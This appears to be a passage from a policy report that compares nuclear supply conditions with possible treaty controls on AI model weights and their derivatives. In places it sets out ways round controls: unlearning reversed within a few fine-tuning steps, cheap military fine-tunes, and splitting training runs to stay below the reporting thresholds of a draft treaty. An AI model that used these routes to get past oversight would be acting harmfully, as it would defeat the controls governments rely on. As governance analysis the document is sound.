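Section 123a states a duration only for its first condition, which covers safeguards. For the other conditions, drafters rely on survival clauses, which list the articles that remain in force after an agreement ends.

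Under a typical clause in the 2008 agreement between the United States and India, the articles on reprocessing, retransfer, physical protection, peaceful use and safeguards outlast the agreement. They apply as long as any covered item remains in the recipient's territory or under its control, or until both governments agree that the material is no longer usable for any nuclear activity relevant to safeguards. India therefore cannot decide on its own that these duties have ended. The two countries had disagreed about which duties outlived a supply agreement in their earlier dispute over fuel for the Tarapur reactors.

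These survival clauses also matter if a state leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its comprehensive agreement with the IAEA would end, but its promises to the United States about American-supplied fuel would remain in force. The United States could also use its right to demand the return of the fuel and any plutonium made from it. The clauses preserve the state's legal duty, but someone would still have to carry out inspections.

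A contract for AI weights could have a survival clause too. The supplier might provide updates and support for five years, while the ban on military fine-tuning continued for as long as the customer held the weights or anything made from them. Because a customer can send weights abroad and still keep a copy, the clause would need some other condition for ending.

### How safeguards on material end

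Under INFCIRC/66, safeguards on nuclear material can end in several ways. Besides substitution, the main ones apply when the material is returned to the supplier, is removed from a safeguarded plant, becomes physically unusable or is put to non-nuclear use.

Under paragraph 26(a), safeguards end on material returned to the state that supplied it, if that supply was the only reason for them and the material was not "improved" in the meantime. Improvement includes raising the concentration of fissionable isotopes or increasing the amount of them that a plant could separate chemically. Fresh fuel that a customer returns unused meets these conditions. Used fuel has gained plutonium, so safeguards on it can end on its return only after someone has separated the plutonium or safeguards on the plutonium have ended in some other way. A fine-tuned model is likewise an improved version of what the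 supplier delivered, and the supplier may never have seen the new version.

Paragraph 26(b) covers material that came under safeguards only because an operator used it in a safeguarded plant. If a country burns its own uranium in a supplied reactor and then reprocesses it, safeguards can end on the leftover uranium but must continue on the plutonium. A comparable rule for a supplied data center would release a company's own model if the company had only run it there, but would still apply to any version it had trained there.

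Under paragraph 26(c), safeguards end when the IAEA determines that the material meets one of three descriptions:

- It has been consumed, as when a reactor splits plutonium atoms.
- It is so diluted that nobody can use it for any nuclear activity relevant to safeguards.
- It has become "practicably irrecoverable", as with traces of plutonium in some kinds of waste.

A state cannot end safeguards by itself. Under the NRC's *§ 75.28 Termination from IAEA safeguards* (2018), the US government makes a request, the IAEA may then end safeguards, and the NRC informs the companies concerned.

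The test of irrecoverability is strict. In 1988, a group of experts advising the IAEA concluded that used fuel does not meet it even after burial in a permanent repository hundreds of meters underground. A state could dig the fuel up again, and the fission products that make it dangerous to handle decay much faster than the plutonium. The IAEA therefore plans to keep safeguards on repositories after operators have sealed them.

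Under paragraph 27, a state that wants to put safeguarded uranium or thorium to a non-nuclear use, such as making alloys or ceramics, must agree with the IAEA on when safeguards may end. The paragraph applies only to source material, so a state could not use it to release plutonium from safeguards.

For nuclear material, then, perpetuity means until the IAEA agrees that the material no longer matters.

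### Withdrawal for submarines

Under comprehensive safeguards, a state can also withdraw material from safeguards for use in a submarine reactor while the material is still fully usable. Rockwood explains that the drafters of the Non-Proliferation Treaty wanted to accommodate states interested in nuclear-powered ships.

Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153 requires the state to tell the IAEA about the planned activity, show that it is breaking no earlier promise, such as the ban on military purposes in US supply agreements, and make clear that it will not use the material for explosives while safeguards are off. The state and the IAEA then agree on an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply.

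The state has to keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the withdrawn material. The agency agrees only to matters such as timing and reporting. It does not approve the military activity or receive classified information about it. Safeguards apply again as soon as the state returns the material to peaceful use.

Paragraph 14 sets no limit on how long material can stay outside ordinary inspection. The reactor in a modern American attack submarine runs for more than 30 years on its first load of fuel, so uranium that goes into a similar submarine in 2035 might not return to ordinary inspection until the late 2060s.

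No state has yet used the exception, but three are preparing to. Australia plans to replace six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones, with help from the United States and the United Kingdom. In late 2025, the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, reported detailed talks with the IAEA on how to divide the new facilities into accounting areas and design them for inspection. In June 2026, its *Agenda item 11* (2026) described the talks as ongoing. Once the arrangement is final, the IAEA's director general will send it to the Board for "appropriate action", a phrase that leaves open whether the Board has to approve it. The *EU Statement on Agenda Item 11* (2026), from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), noted Australia's commitment not to enrich uranium, make nuclear fuel or reprocess used fuel for the program.

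Brazil is developing its own submarine reactor. Brazil's exception, which the text calls "special procedures", is in an agreement with Argentina, the IAEA and the two countries' joint inspection agency. Shimizu (2025) said in *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting* that Brazil and the IAEA had accelerated their technical discussions and that inspectors were regularly verifying design information.

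South Korea formally asked to begin consultations in September 2026, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026). It hopes to launch its first nuclear-powered submarine in the mid-2030s. The Australian mission's *IAEA Board of Governors 2026* (2026) shows that the Board's meeting on November 18, 2026 had a separate agenda item for each of the three programs. Neither Australia nor Brazil appears to have concluded its arrangement by then.

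Rauf (2026), a former IAEA official, argues that the three programs will exploit critical weaknesses in the safeguards system. He expects them to involve several thousand kilograms of uranium, some of it enriched to 93 to 97.3 percent. The IAEA's significant quantity for highly enriched uranium is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, so a metric ton of uranium enriched to 93 percent contains about 37 significant quantities. Supporters of the Australian program reply that the fuel will arrive in sealed reactors and that Australia will have no plant that could process it.

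An AI treaty with a similar exception could require a state to report the hash of each model it withdrew for military use. But a military could return the original file unchanged after ten years and keep every version it had made from that file, whereas inspectors can check how much of a navy's uranium comes back.

### Deleting a model

Deletion is the nearest AI counterpart to consumption. At two bytes per weight, a trillion-weight model takes up two terabytes and fits on one ordinary drive.

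Inspectors could confirm that a particular drive no longer holds the model by using a method Perito and Tsudik proposed in 2010 in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*. The inspector sends a device enough random data to fill its entire memory (eight terabytes for an eight-terabyte drive), then asks for a short code calculated from all of it. If the device has no hidden memory and no outside help, it can return the right code only by overwriting whatever it held before.

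This does not show whether there are other drives. Suppose a state has made 20 copies and inspectors have a 95 percent chance of finding each one, independently of the rest. Their chance of finding all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. A single missed copy could replace all the others, and the inspectors would not know how many copies to look for.

Regulators that order a company to delete a model rely partly on the company's word. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, the company behind a photo app, to delete facial recognition models it had developed with its users' data. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a statement under penalty of perjury. The threat of prosecution for perjury works much less well on a foreign ministry than on executives who live under the regulator's jurisdiction.

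A treaty could suspend a state's duty to report on a model when the model is deleted, and reinstate the duty if a copy turned up. INFCIRC/66 has a similar rule for exports. IAEA safeguards on material end when it moves abroad under another acceptable safeguards system, but they resume if it returns to the country where the agency had safeguarded it.

### Removing a capability

A developer could instead keep the model and remove the ability that made it dangerous, which researchers call "unlearning" when it is done after training. Removal would end a duty in the way dilution does for plutonium only if the ability were practicably irrecoverable. Researchers can test that by training the model further to see whether the ability comes back.

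Information removed by most unlearning methods is easy to recover. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have removed, then asked about other removed facts that nobody could infer from the first set. The models recovered 88 percent of their original accuracy, so most of the information must still have been in the weights. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues compared leading unlearning methods and could undo them within 16 steps of fine-tuning. A step is one round of adjustments to the weights, and an ordinary fine-tune may take thousands.

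Keeping the knowledge out from the start works better. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out text related to biological weapons before training models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times what earlier methods had withstood.

That is a large improvement, but the attack was still a cheap one. By the usual formula, it took

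6 × 6.9 billion weights × 300 million tokens ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP.

At the chip speed and price used earlier, this costs about $17 and takes about 0.05 percent of the compute used to train the model. A state that really wanted the missing ability could spend thousands of times more. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt.

Two other papers from 2025 had similar findings. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues steered unwanted knowledge into a chosen set of weights during training, then deleted those weights. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many steps as it did after a standard unlearning method. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues found that an ability stays suppressed much longer if the developer, after suppressing it, distills the model into a partly randomized copy of itself.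 The resulting model was about as robust as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and took 60 to 80 percent as much compute.

Even a perfect method for removing a capability from a model would change only the copy the developer treated. Any earlier copy would still have the capability, whereas a kilogram of plutonium that a plant has diluted is no longer available in concentrated form. Removal could therefore justify lighter duties on the treated version, such as permission to share it more widely, but not an end to the duty on the original.

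### A sunset tied to capability

Plutonium from the 1940s would still work in a weapon, but a leading AI model soon has many equals. Controlling a model achieves little once anyone can download a better one. The research group Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that anyone with a single high-end gaming chip could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier.

A treaty could end the duty after a fixed number of years, but this would bring back the problem that the IAEA's Board dealt with in 1973. The duty would end on that date even if the model still mattered, and a state could plan around it. A capability test is closer to paragraph 26(c), because somebody has to determine that the model is no longer significant.

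One possible test compares the declared model with the best one whose weights are public. The duty would end when

public model's score ≥ declared model's score + possible gain from further training.

The last term is necessary because old models can be improved. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) estimated that most of the cheap enhancements it studied, such as fine-tuning a model to use tools, helped as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, and some as much as a twentyfold increase.

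Suppose the declared model scores 100 on some scale and further training could add 8 points. The best public model scores 90, and its successors gain 12 points a year. Public models reach 108 after 18 months, and the duty ends. If new techniques also raise the declared model's potential by 4 points a year, the public models close the gap by 8 points a year and need 27 months.

The scale would have to measure specific dangerous abilities, because a public model might be better at most things and still much worse at designing pathogens. Some dangers also fade faster than others. A model that finds flaws in software becomes less of a threat as defenders use newer models to fix those flaws, but instructions for making a toxin will work as well in ten years as they do today.

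The test also depends on what else the treaty does. If the treaty keeps the most capable models from being published, public models may never reach 108, in which case the duty on the declared model would continue indefinitely. That is reasonable, since the model would still offer something nobody can freely obtain. But a state could not know in advance how long its duty would last, and a government that published a strong model could end other states' duties as well as its own.

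Derivatives would need their own determinations of when safeguards end. An expiry date for safeguards on the original model gives little basis for ending them on a version that a military has spent five years improving. INFCIRC/66 already separates the two questions for nuclear fuel. Returning uranium to its supplier or removing it from a safeguarded plant does not end safeguards on the plutonium made in it.

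## What happened when suppliers' conditions were tested

India promised Canada that it would use a Canadian reactor, and everything the reactor produced, only for peaceful purposes. On May 18, 1974, it exploded a nuclear device made with the reactor's plutonium and maintained that it had kept the promise.

### India's 1974 test

Canada agreed in 1956 to supply India with a 40-megawatt (thermal) research reactor, and the United States sold India about 19 metric tons of heavy water to run it. The reactor, which became known as CIRUS from the initials of Canada, India and the United States, started up in 1960. It never came under IAEA safeguards.

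A reactor of this type makes roughly 0.9 grams of plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat. If CIRUS ran 70 percent of the time, it made about 9 kilograms a year. India separated the plutonium at a plant it had built itself and used about 6 kilograms in the device.

The agreement with Canada covered the reactor and "any products resulting from its use". This included plutonium made from India's own uranium, much as the IAEA's rules on produced material later would. The American heavy-water contract was narrower. It restricted the heavy water to research into and use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes, and that clause did not mention plutonium.

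The governments therefore argued about the meaning of "peaceful" and hardly at all about where the plutonium came from. India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion", of a kind that might one day be used for mining or excavation. This position had some basis in 1974, since the United States and the Soviet Union both had programs for such explosions and Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised to share their benefits. The treaty nevertheless bans its non-nuclear-weapon members from making any nuclear explosive, because a device that can dig a harbor can also destroy a city. India had not joined the treaty.

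Both suppliers had told India how they read the promise. The United States said in a November 1970 note that it would not regard using CIRUS plutonium in a peaceful explosive as a peaceful purpose. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, wrote to Indira Gandhi in 1971 that testing such an explosive would make Canada reassess its nuclear cooperation. Gandhi replied that there was no need to interpret the agreements in light of a hypothetical event. After the test, the suppliers could show that they had warned India, but not that India had agreed to their reading. Raja Ramanna, who had led the project, acknowledged in 1997 that the device had been a bomb.

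Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days and ended it in 1976. The decision hurt India, which had to finish a second power reactor in Rajasthan without Canadian help and did not bring it into commercial operation until 1981. But Canada did not recover any plutonium, and CIRUS ran until the end of 2010, producing more material for India's weapons program.

The American response was milder. US officials at first told Congress that the American heavy water had leaked away and that India had replaced it with its own before the test. In 1976, they conceded that some of it had probably still been in the reactor. Proportional accounting would have cast doubt on the first claim. Even if CIRUS had lost 10 percent of its heavy water every year and India had replaced the loss, the American share after 14 years would have been 0.9¹⁴, or about 23 percent.

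Because of the test, later buyers faced explicit bans on nuclear explosives in new IAEA agreements from 1975 and under the US law of 1978.

### Fuel for Tarapur

The 1978 law soon caused a second dispute with India. In 1963, the United States had agreed to supply two American reactors at Tarapur, north of Mumbai, with enriched uranium for 30 years. India agreed to use only that fuel, to accept safeguards on the plant, and not to reprocess the used fuel until both governments determined that safeguards there would be effective.

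After a two-year grace period, the new law stopped exports to any non-nuclear-weapon state that did not accept comprehensive safeguards. India refused, arguing that Congress could not add a condition to a contract the two governments had signed 15 years earlier.

In 1980, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declined to license two more fuel shipments to India, and President Jimmy Carter overruled it. The House of Representatives voted to block the shipments, but the Senate supported Carter by 48 votes to 46. Carter approved the shipments partly to protect US rights over the fuel India already had. A refusal might have let India claim that the United States had broken the agreement and so released India from its duty not to reprocess that fuel.

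In 1982 the two governments agreed that France would supply the fuel instead. After the 1963 agreement expired in October 1993, China and later Russia supplied Tarapur.

By then the used fuel held a large amount of plutonium. India argued that its duties to the United States had ended when the agreement did, if not earlier. The United States maintained that its consent right over reprocessing continued. No court or tribunal decided who was right. India left the fuel in storage and made a new safeguards agreement with the IAEA in 1994, so inspectors kept their access. In practice the United States got much of what it wanted, but this outcome depended on India's choice. Later US agreements avoid this argument by listing the duties that continue after the agreement ends.

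Tarapur also shows why cutting off supply is an awkward remedy. The threat gives the supplier influence only while the recipient needs the next delivery and cannot get it elsewhere. Carrying it out ends that influence and gives the recipient a grievance. An AI company that stopped providing updates to a customer that already held its weights would be in a similar position, except that the customer could keep using the old weights indefinitely.

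### Pressure on Taiwan

Taiwan bought a Canadian research reactor of the same general design and power as CIRUS. The Taiwanese reactor started up in 1973 under IAEA safeguards. Taiwan's nuclear institute also built a small reprocessing laboratory. Unlike India, Taiwan relied on the United States for almost everything that mattered to its nuclear plans. American companies were building its first power reactors, and the United States enriched the fuel. The United States also gave Taiwan military protection that no other country was likely to replace.

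In September 1976, after US officials had complained about the laboratory, Taiwan promised in writing not to acquire reprocessing plants or do any work related to reprocessing. American experts visited early the next year and came away dissatisfied. The United States then demanded that Taiwan dismantle the laboratory, shut down the reactor for a time and return a small amount of plutonium that the United States had supplied for research. It made clear that nuclear cooperation was at stake, and Taiwan complied.

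The settlement held for about ten years. In the 1980s, Taiwan secretly began building another plutonium separation facility. The United States learned of it from Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at the nuclear institute and CIA informant, who left for the United States in January 1988. Under renewed pressure, Taiwan abandoned the facility and permanently closed the reactor. Much of the reactor's used fuel went to the United States.

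South Korea gave up its French reprocessing plant in 1976 in similar circumstances. The United States could not veto a French sale, but it could delay financing for South Korea's next power reactor and raise doubts about the alliance. In both cases, US officials could base their objections on the legal conditions, and the other government had reason to listen because it depended on the United States.

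The success in Taiwan was limited. Taiwan remained interested in plutonium after its first promise, and it took an informer inside the program to expose the second attempt.

### Whether the United States has used its right of return

The United States appears to have formally invoked its right to demand the return of nuclear supplies after a test or a safeguards breach in no publicly known case. India's tests in May 1998 were not a clear occasion to do so, because the Tarapur agreement predated the 1978 law in which Congress required this right, and it had already expired.

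Some governments have returned material by agreement, as Taiwan did with its research plutonium. In 2016, Japan shipped 331 kilograms of plutonium, more than 40 significant quantities, from a research facility to the United States, two years after the governments had announced the plan. Part of it had originally come from Britain and France. Japan had broken no promise, though, so the transfer is weak evidence of whether a government would hand over material after a breach. A government that has just tested a bomb has an obvious reason to keep its plutonium.

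Stopping future exports is easier, since it requires nothing from the recipient. Kerr and Nikitin write that section 129 of the Atomic Energy Act requires the United States to stop nuclear exports to a non-nuclear-weapon state if the president determines that it has tested a nuclear device, ended IAEA safeguards or materially violated them. A material breach of the supply agreement by any country has the same effect. The president may waive the cutoff by finding that it would seriously harm nonproliferation goals or endanger US security. Congress then has 60 days of session to overturn the waiver with a joint resolution.

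Even this supposedly automatic penalty therefore depends on political judgments: whether the president is willing to declare a breach and whether stopping exports is worth the damage to relations with the other country.

### The Emirati bargain

A supplier can also ask for stricter terms before it sells anything. In 2009, the United Arab Emirates agreed not to possess any enrichment or reprocessing plant on its territory. Unlike an ordinary consent right, this ban applies wherever the uranium or equipment came from, so inspectors who found an enrichment plant could establish a breach without tracing the origin of either.

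The Emirates also had to bring into force an additional protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access, before the United States would license nuclear exports. If the Emirates breaks the ban, the United States may end cooperation and demand the return of its supplies and the plutonium made with them. The right of return therefore also covers activities that IAEA safeguards would allow.

A State Department spokesman called these terms the "gold standard" in 2010. The Obama administration decided in 2013 not to insist on them everywhere, and its 2014 agreement with Vietnam stated only that Vietnam intended to buy its fuel on the world market. Of the 26 US agreements in force, only those with the Emirates and Taiwan meet the standard, according to Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*.

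The Emirates protected itself against being the only country in the region to accept such limits. Its agreement permits revision if the United States gives a neighbor more permissive terms.

### The Saudi agreement

Saudi Arabia refused the same terms during more than a decade of talks. The two countries' energy ministers signed a different agreement on July 20 and 22, 2026. The Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that criticizes the deal, analyzed the text and its accompanying documents.

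Saudi Arabia may enrich uranium covered by the agreement only if the two governments first carry out a two-year study of enrichment and conversion and then agree to it in writing. A plant using American technology could enrich uranium up to 5 percent, or up to 20 percent after a further study. Enriching to 20 percent takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

Formally, the United States keeps its consent right, and the study might find no case for a plant. Menton quotes the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, as saying that Saudi Arabia has no near-term reason to enrich uranium because it does not yet have a reactor. But an ordinary agreement does not set out how the recipient might obtain consent to enrich. If the United States now refuses, it will have to explain why the study did not satisfy it.

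Press reports describe an American-built "black box" enrichment plant, whose workings Saudi staff would not see. They also say that if the study concludes against such a plant, Saudi Arabia could develop enrichment itself or with another supplier after ten years. The details may be in two confidential letters that the administration sent to Congress.

The inspection terms are just as unusual. Saudi Arabia has a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, but the United States did not require it to adopt an additional protocol. Instead, the IAEA will carry out extra inspections under a separate US-Saudi agreement, which the agency's Board must approve before any nuclear cooperation begins.

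These extra inspections apply at "covered sites", where any enrichment, conversion, fuel fabrication or reprocessing under the US agreement must take place. Inspectors can visit on 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they are already there, and take environmental samples. Saudi Arabia must also give the IAEA a ten-year plan for its fuel activities.

A uranium mine that Saudi Arabia ran alone would apparently not be a covered site. The agreement also does not appear to give inspectors the additional protocol's right to seek access to undeclared places. If a visit to a covered site leaves a question open, the two governments only have to consult the IAEA about how to resolve it.

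The extra access is therefore strongest where American companies are already present and weakest where a secret program would be. An AI treaty would have the same weakness if it gave inspectors special access only to data centers built with a supplier's chips.

The agreement's defenders argue that a perfect standard is useless if the customer rejects it. Saudi Arabia had invited bids from Russian and Chinese companies, and the agreement commits it to working with "qualified suppliers", a term intended to favor American ones. Menton accepts that Russia and China have asked for fewer assurances in the past, but notes that neither has shown much interest in exporting enrichment technology. The threat of losing the sale is therefore more convincing for reactors than for enrichment.

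President Trump sent the agreement to Congress on August 24. Like other ordinary supply agreements, it can take effect after 90 days of continuous session unless Congress blocks it, which would need enough votes to overcome a veto. On December 3, AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) expected the agreement to enter into force later that month. Trump has also said that cooperation depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognized Israel, although the agreement's text does not include this condition. The Democrats, who won both houses in November, could also obstruct the deal when the new Congress meets.

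### South Korea's request

South Korea is asking for more freedom under an agreement that runs until November 2035. The agreement lets a joint high-level commission approve enrichment below 20 percent. In a joint fact sheet in November 2025, the United States went further and supported a path to civilian enrichment and reprocessing. The fact sheet also covered nuclear-powered submarines, tariffs and $350 billion in South Korean investment.

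*S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines* (Park, 2026) reported that formal talks opened on June 2, 2026. They have made almost no progress since. *Seoul's deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington* (Ji, 2026) says that the commitments are not legally conditional on one another, but that South Korea's National Security Office has acknowledged that delays in the investment projects have held up the security talks. South Korea's nuclear export association has hired a Washington lobbying firm (김, 2026, *韓·美 원자력 협력 교착에… KNA, 美 로비업체와 계약*). As of early November, South Korea had not obtained wider consent.

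The Saudi terms have become part of South Korea's argument. Within days of the signing, the Korea Times editorial *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) cited them as a reason to upgrade the country's own rights. One difference, the Arms Control Association notes, is that the talks with South Korea do not involve transferring American enrichment technology.

| | United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia | South Korea |
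|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Banned | Possible with written consent after a two-year study | Possible below 20 percent if a joint commission approves |
| Additional protocol | Required before US exports | Not required; extra inspection at covered sites | In force |
| Position in late 2026 | In force until December 2039 | Awaiting entry into force | In force until November 2035; talks on wider consent stalled |

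The three cases suggest that the strength of a consent right depends on how much the recipient needs the supplier. They also show that one agreement affects the next. A concession to Saudi Arabia strengthens South Korea's case and may reopen the Emirati agreement, so the United States cannot easily treat any one agreement as an exception. AI suppliers would face the same difficulty if a treaty let each negotiate its own terms for derivatives.

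### Meta's license and the Chinese military

AI companies have also attached conditions to what others make with their products. In July 2023, Meta released its Llama 2 models for download under its own license. Users could fine-tune the models and owned their modifications. Anyone who passed on the models or a derivative also had to pass on the license, so its conditions were meant to apply to each new holder.

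The license also restricted distillation by forbidding developers to use Llama 2's answers to improve any other large language model. In July 2024, Meta replaced this kind of ban with a labeling rule in the Llama 3.1 license. Developers could now train other models on Llama's answers, but if they distributed such a model, its name had to begin with "Llama".

Meta's acceptable use policy prohibited military, warfare and espionage applications. If a user broke the terms, Meta could end the license, and the user had to stop using the Llama materials and delete them. On paper, these terms combined a peaceful-use condition with something like a right of return. But Meta kept no consent right over individual fine-tunes or transfers and had no inspectors.

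In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had used an early Llama model with 13 billion weights to build ChatBIT, a military chatbot meant to gather and process intelligence and help with operational decisions. Some of them worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese military's main research body. The researchers had described the work in a paper that June.

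The researchers fine-tuned the model on only about 100,000 military dialogues. If each was 300 tokens long, one pass through them would take

6 × 13 billion weights × 30 million tokens ≈ 2.3 × 10^18 FLOP.

At the chip speed and price used earlier, the fine-tune would have taken about an hour and a half on one chip and cost about $3. Meta trained its early 13-billion-weight models on at least a trillion tokens, so the fine-tune would have used at most 0.003 percent of the original compute. That is far below every compute threshold in current law. Such a small fine-tune probably did not improve the model's general capabilities much, and there is no public evidence that Chinese forces put ChatBIT into service.

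Meta said any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorized and contrary to its policy. It also called the role of a single outdated model irrelevant given how much China was investing in AI. There is no public record of Meta suing the researchers or getting them to delete anything. It had little means of doing either, since the researchers already had the weights and worked for a foreign military.

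A few days after the report, Meta announced that it would let US defense and national security agencies and their contractors use Llama. It soon extended this permission to several close US allies, so the ban on military use now applied only to other countries' militaries. Nuclear suppliers also exempt allies from their ordinary policies, but they can withhold fuel from a country they refuse to supply, whereas Meta had already let anyone download the models.

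ChatBIT became known only because its developers published a paper. If they hadn't, Meta would have needed a reason to suspect them and then access to the model to test whether it was derived from one of Meta's.

### The June 2026 export order

The US government had far more success in June 2026 with models that their developer had kept on its own servers. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 widely that week but had restricted Mythos 5, the more capable version, because of cybersecurity concerns.

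The order applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026), and it took them offline that same day. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access on July 1.

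The government's reasons remain partly unclear. Anthropic said the directive did not specify the national security concern and called the matter a "misunderstanding" (AP, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). A senior official later blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* attributed the decision to a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and criticized the government for acting without formal tests or agreed thresholds.

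The legal basis was also uncertain. US export regulations treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national, even within the United States, as a "deemed export" to that person's country. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog describes this theory as a strained fit for an AI service. A customer who can query a model has only potential access to answers that do not exist yet, and the Bureau of Industry and Security has said that potential access is not a release. The government could in principle have classified the models as controlled items instead, but the category for model weights came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration had rescinded.

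Anthropic complied without a court ruling on any of this. A weak legal basis mattered less because the government had power over the company, and the company could turn off both models itself.

The order went further than a nuclear consent right in that it stopped people from using the models at all, whereas consent rights over retransfer and reprocessing leave a utility free to run its reactor. But its scope was much narrower. As reported, it covered access to two named models, not any student model that a customer might already have trained on those models' answers. It also could not have retrieved those answers from customers abroad.

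Like the 1978 law at Tarapur, the order imposed a new condition after customers had begun to rely on the product. India responded to the 1978 law by finding other suppliers. A foreign company that lost access to Fable 5 for more than two weeks had a similar reason to consider an open-weight model that no government can switch off, even if it was less capable.

The episode has since influenced how companies release models. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October 2026, Lawfare's "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" argued that the result is a licensing system in practice, although the executive order on testing new models disclaims any license requirement. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* likewise calls the framework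 "voluntary" in name only. The administration reportedly completed the framework in August but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot read the conditions that developers have to satisfy.

### Why some conditions held

The table compares the five cases in which somebody tested or imposed a condition.

| Case | Dependence on the supplier | Wording | How the facts came out | Cost of acting | Result |
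|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRUS | Limited; India could run the reactor and separate the plutonium | "Peaceful" left undefined | India announced the test | Canada gave up its nuclear trade with India | India kept the plutonium |
| Tarapur | Real, until others offered fuel | Unclear after expiry | Both sides argued openly | The United States avoided a complete break | Inspection continued; the legal dispute did not end |
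| Taiwan | Very high | Explicit after 1976 | Visits by experts, then an informer | The United States put cooperation at risk | Taiwan ended the work, twice |
| Llama | None once downloaded | Explicit ban on military use | The developers published a paper | Meta took no known legal action | No known change |
| June 2026 order | Complete; Anthropic ran the models | Broad, with no stated reason | No dispute over what the models were | Mostly fell on Anthropic and its customers | Access stopped the same day |

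The recipient's continuing dependence on the supplier seems to matter most. Taiwan needed American fuel and protection for decades, and Anthropic's customers needed its servers for every answer. India also needed foreign help, but it could use the plutonium it had already separated without that help. The Chinese researchers needed nothing more from Meta. Five cases cannot prove that dependence matters most, particularly since Taiwan was also unusually vulnerable and the June order involved a government acting against a supplier, rather than a supplier acting against a recipient.

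Clearer wording would have denied India the argument that it had kept its promise, and perhaps made a firmer American response easier to justify, though it would not have stopped India from testing. Meta's ban on military use was clear but made no visible difference because nothing enforced it.

Some uses of supplied material are easier to detect than others. Seismographs around the world can detect a nuclear test. Taiwan's preparations were much harder to detect, and a military fine-tune that takes one chip an hour and a half is harder still. A condition on AI derivatives would therefore have to work without a public event like India's 1974 nuclear test, which forced Canada to act.

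The least predictable factor is whether a supplier will enforce its conditions when doing so harms its other interests. The United States was firm with Taiwan but sought compromises with India, whose goodwill it wanted during the Cold War. Recipients know this and can make it harder for a supplier to refuse them by linking the decision to investment, arms sales or regional diplomacy, as the Saudi and South Korean negotiations show. A supplier of AI models would face the same temptation to overlook a breach by an important ally.

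## Whether a treaty could bind the derivatives of declared models

No treaty in force applies to an AI model on the basis of the model it was derived from. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) identifies the Council of Europe's framework convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, as the only binding international treaty on AI.

The convention deals with AI systems in general and sets no threshold for the most capable models. It also excludes national defense, so a state that has joined can fine-tune a model for its military without breaching the convention.

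Political interest in something stronger has grown. In September 2026, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN convention on AI safety. He argued that it was too late to ask for a pause but that new institutions could set safeguards and standards, as Garekar reported in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (2026). Two months later, the UN secretary-general set governments a one-year goal for establishing safeguards, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Researchers wrote the treaty drafts that are detailed enough to show what would happen to a derivative.

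### What the draft treaties cover

The fullest draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. It proposes fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. The articles regulate "training runs", which include fine-tuning, without using the idea of a derivative. They set a separate limit for "post-training", defined as "a training run executed after a model's pre-training". Any further training of a model that existed before the agreement also counts as post-training.

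The draft bans new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23. For permitted runs above 10^22, a state must report in advance, show inspectors the code and data, and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs below 10^22 need no report.

The military fine-tune described earlier, on 17 billion tokens, takes 1.02 × 10^23 FLOP, just over the limit. With 16 billion tokens it would need the inspectors' approval, and with 1.6 billion the state would not have to report it. The ChatBIT fine-tune used less than 1/4,000 of the compute that would require a report. The articles also give no rule for adding up successive runs, so a military could apparently train the same model ten times at 9 × 10^21 FLOP each without reporting any of the runs.

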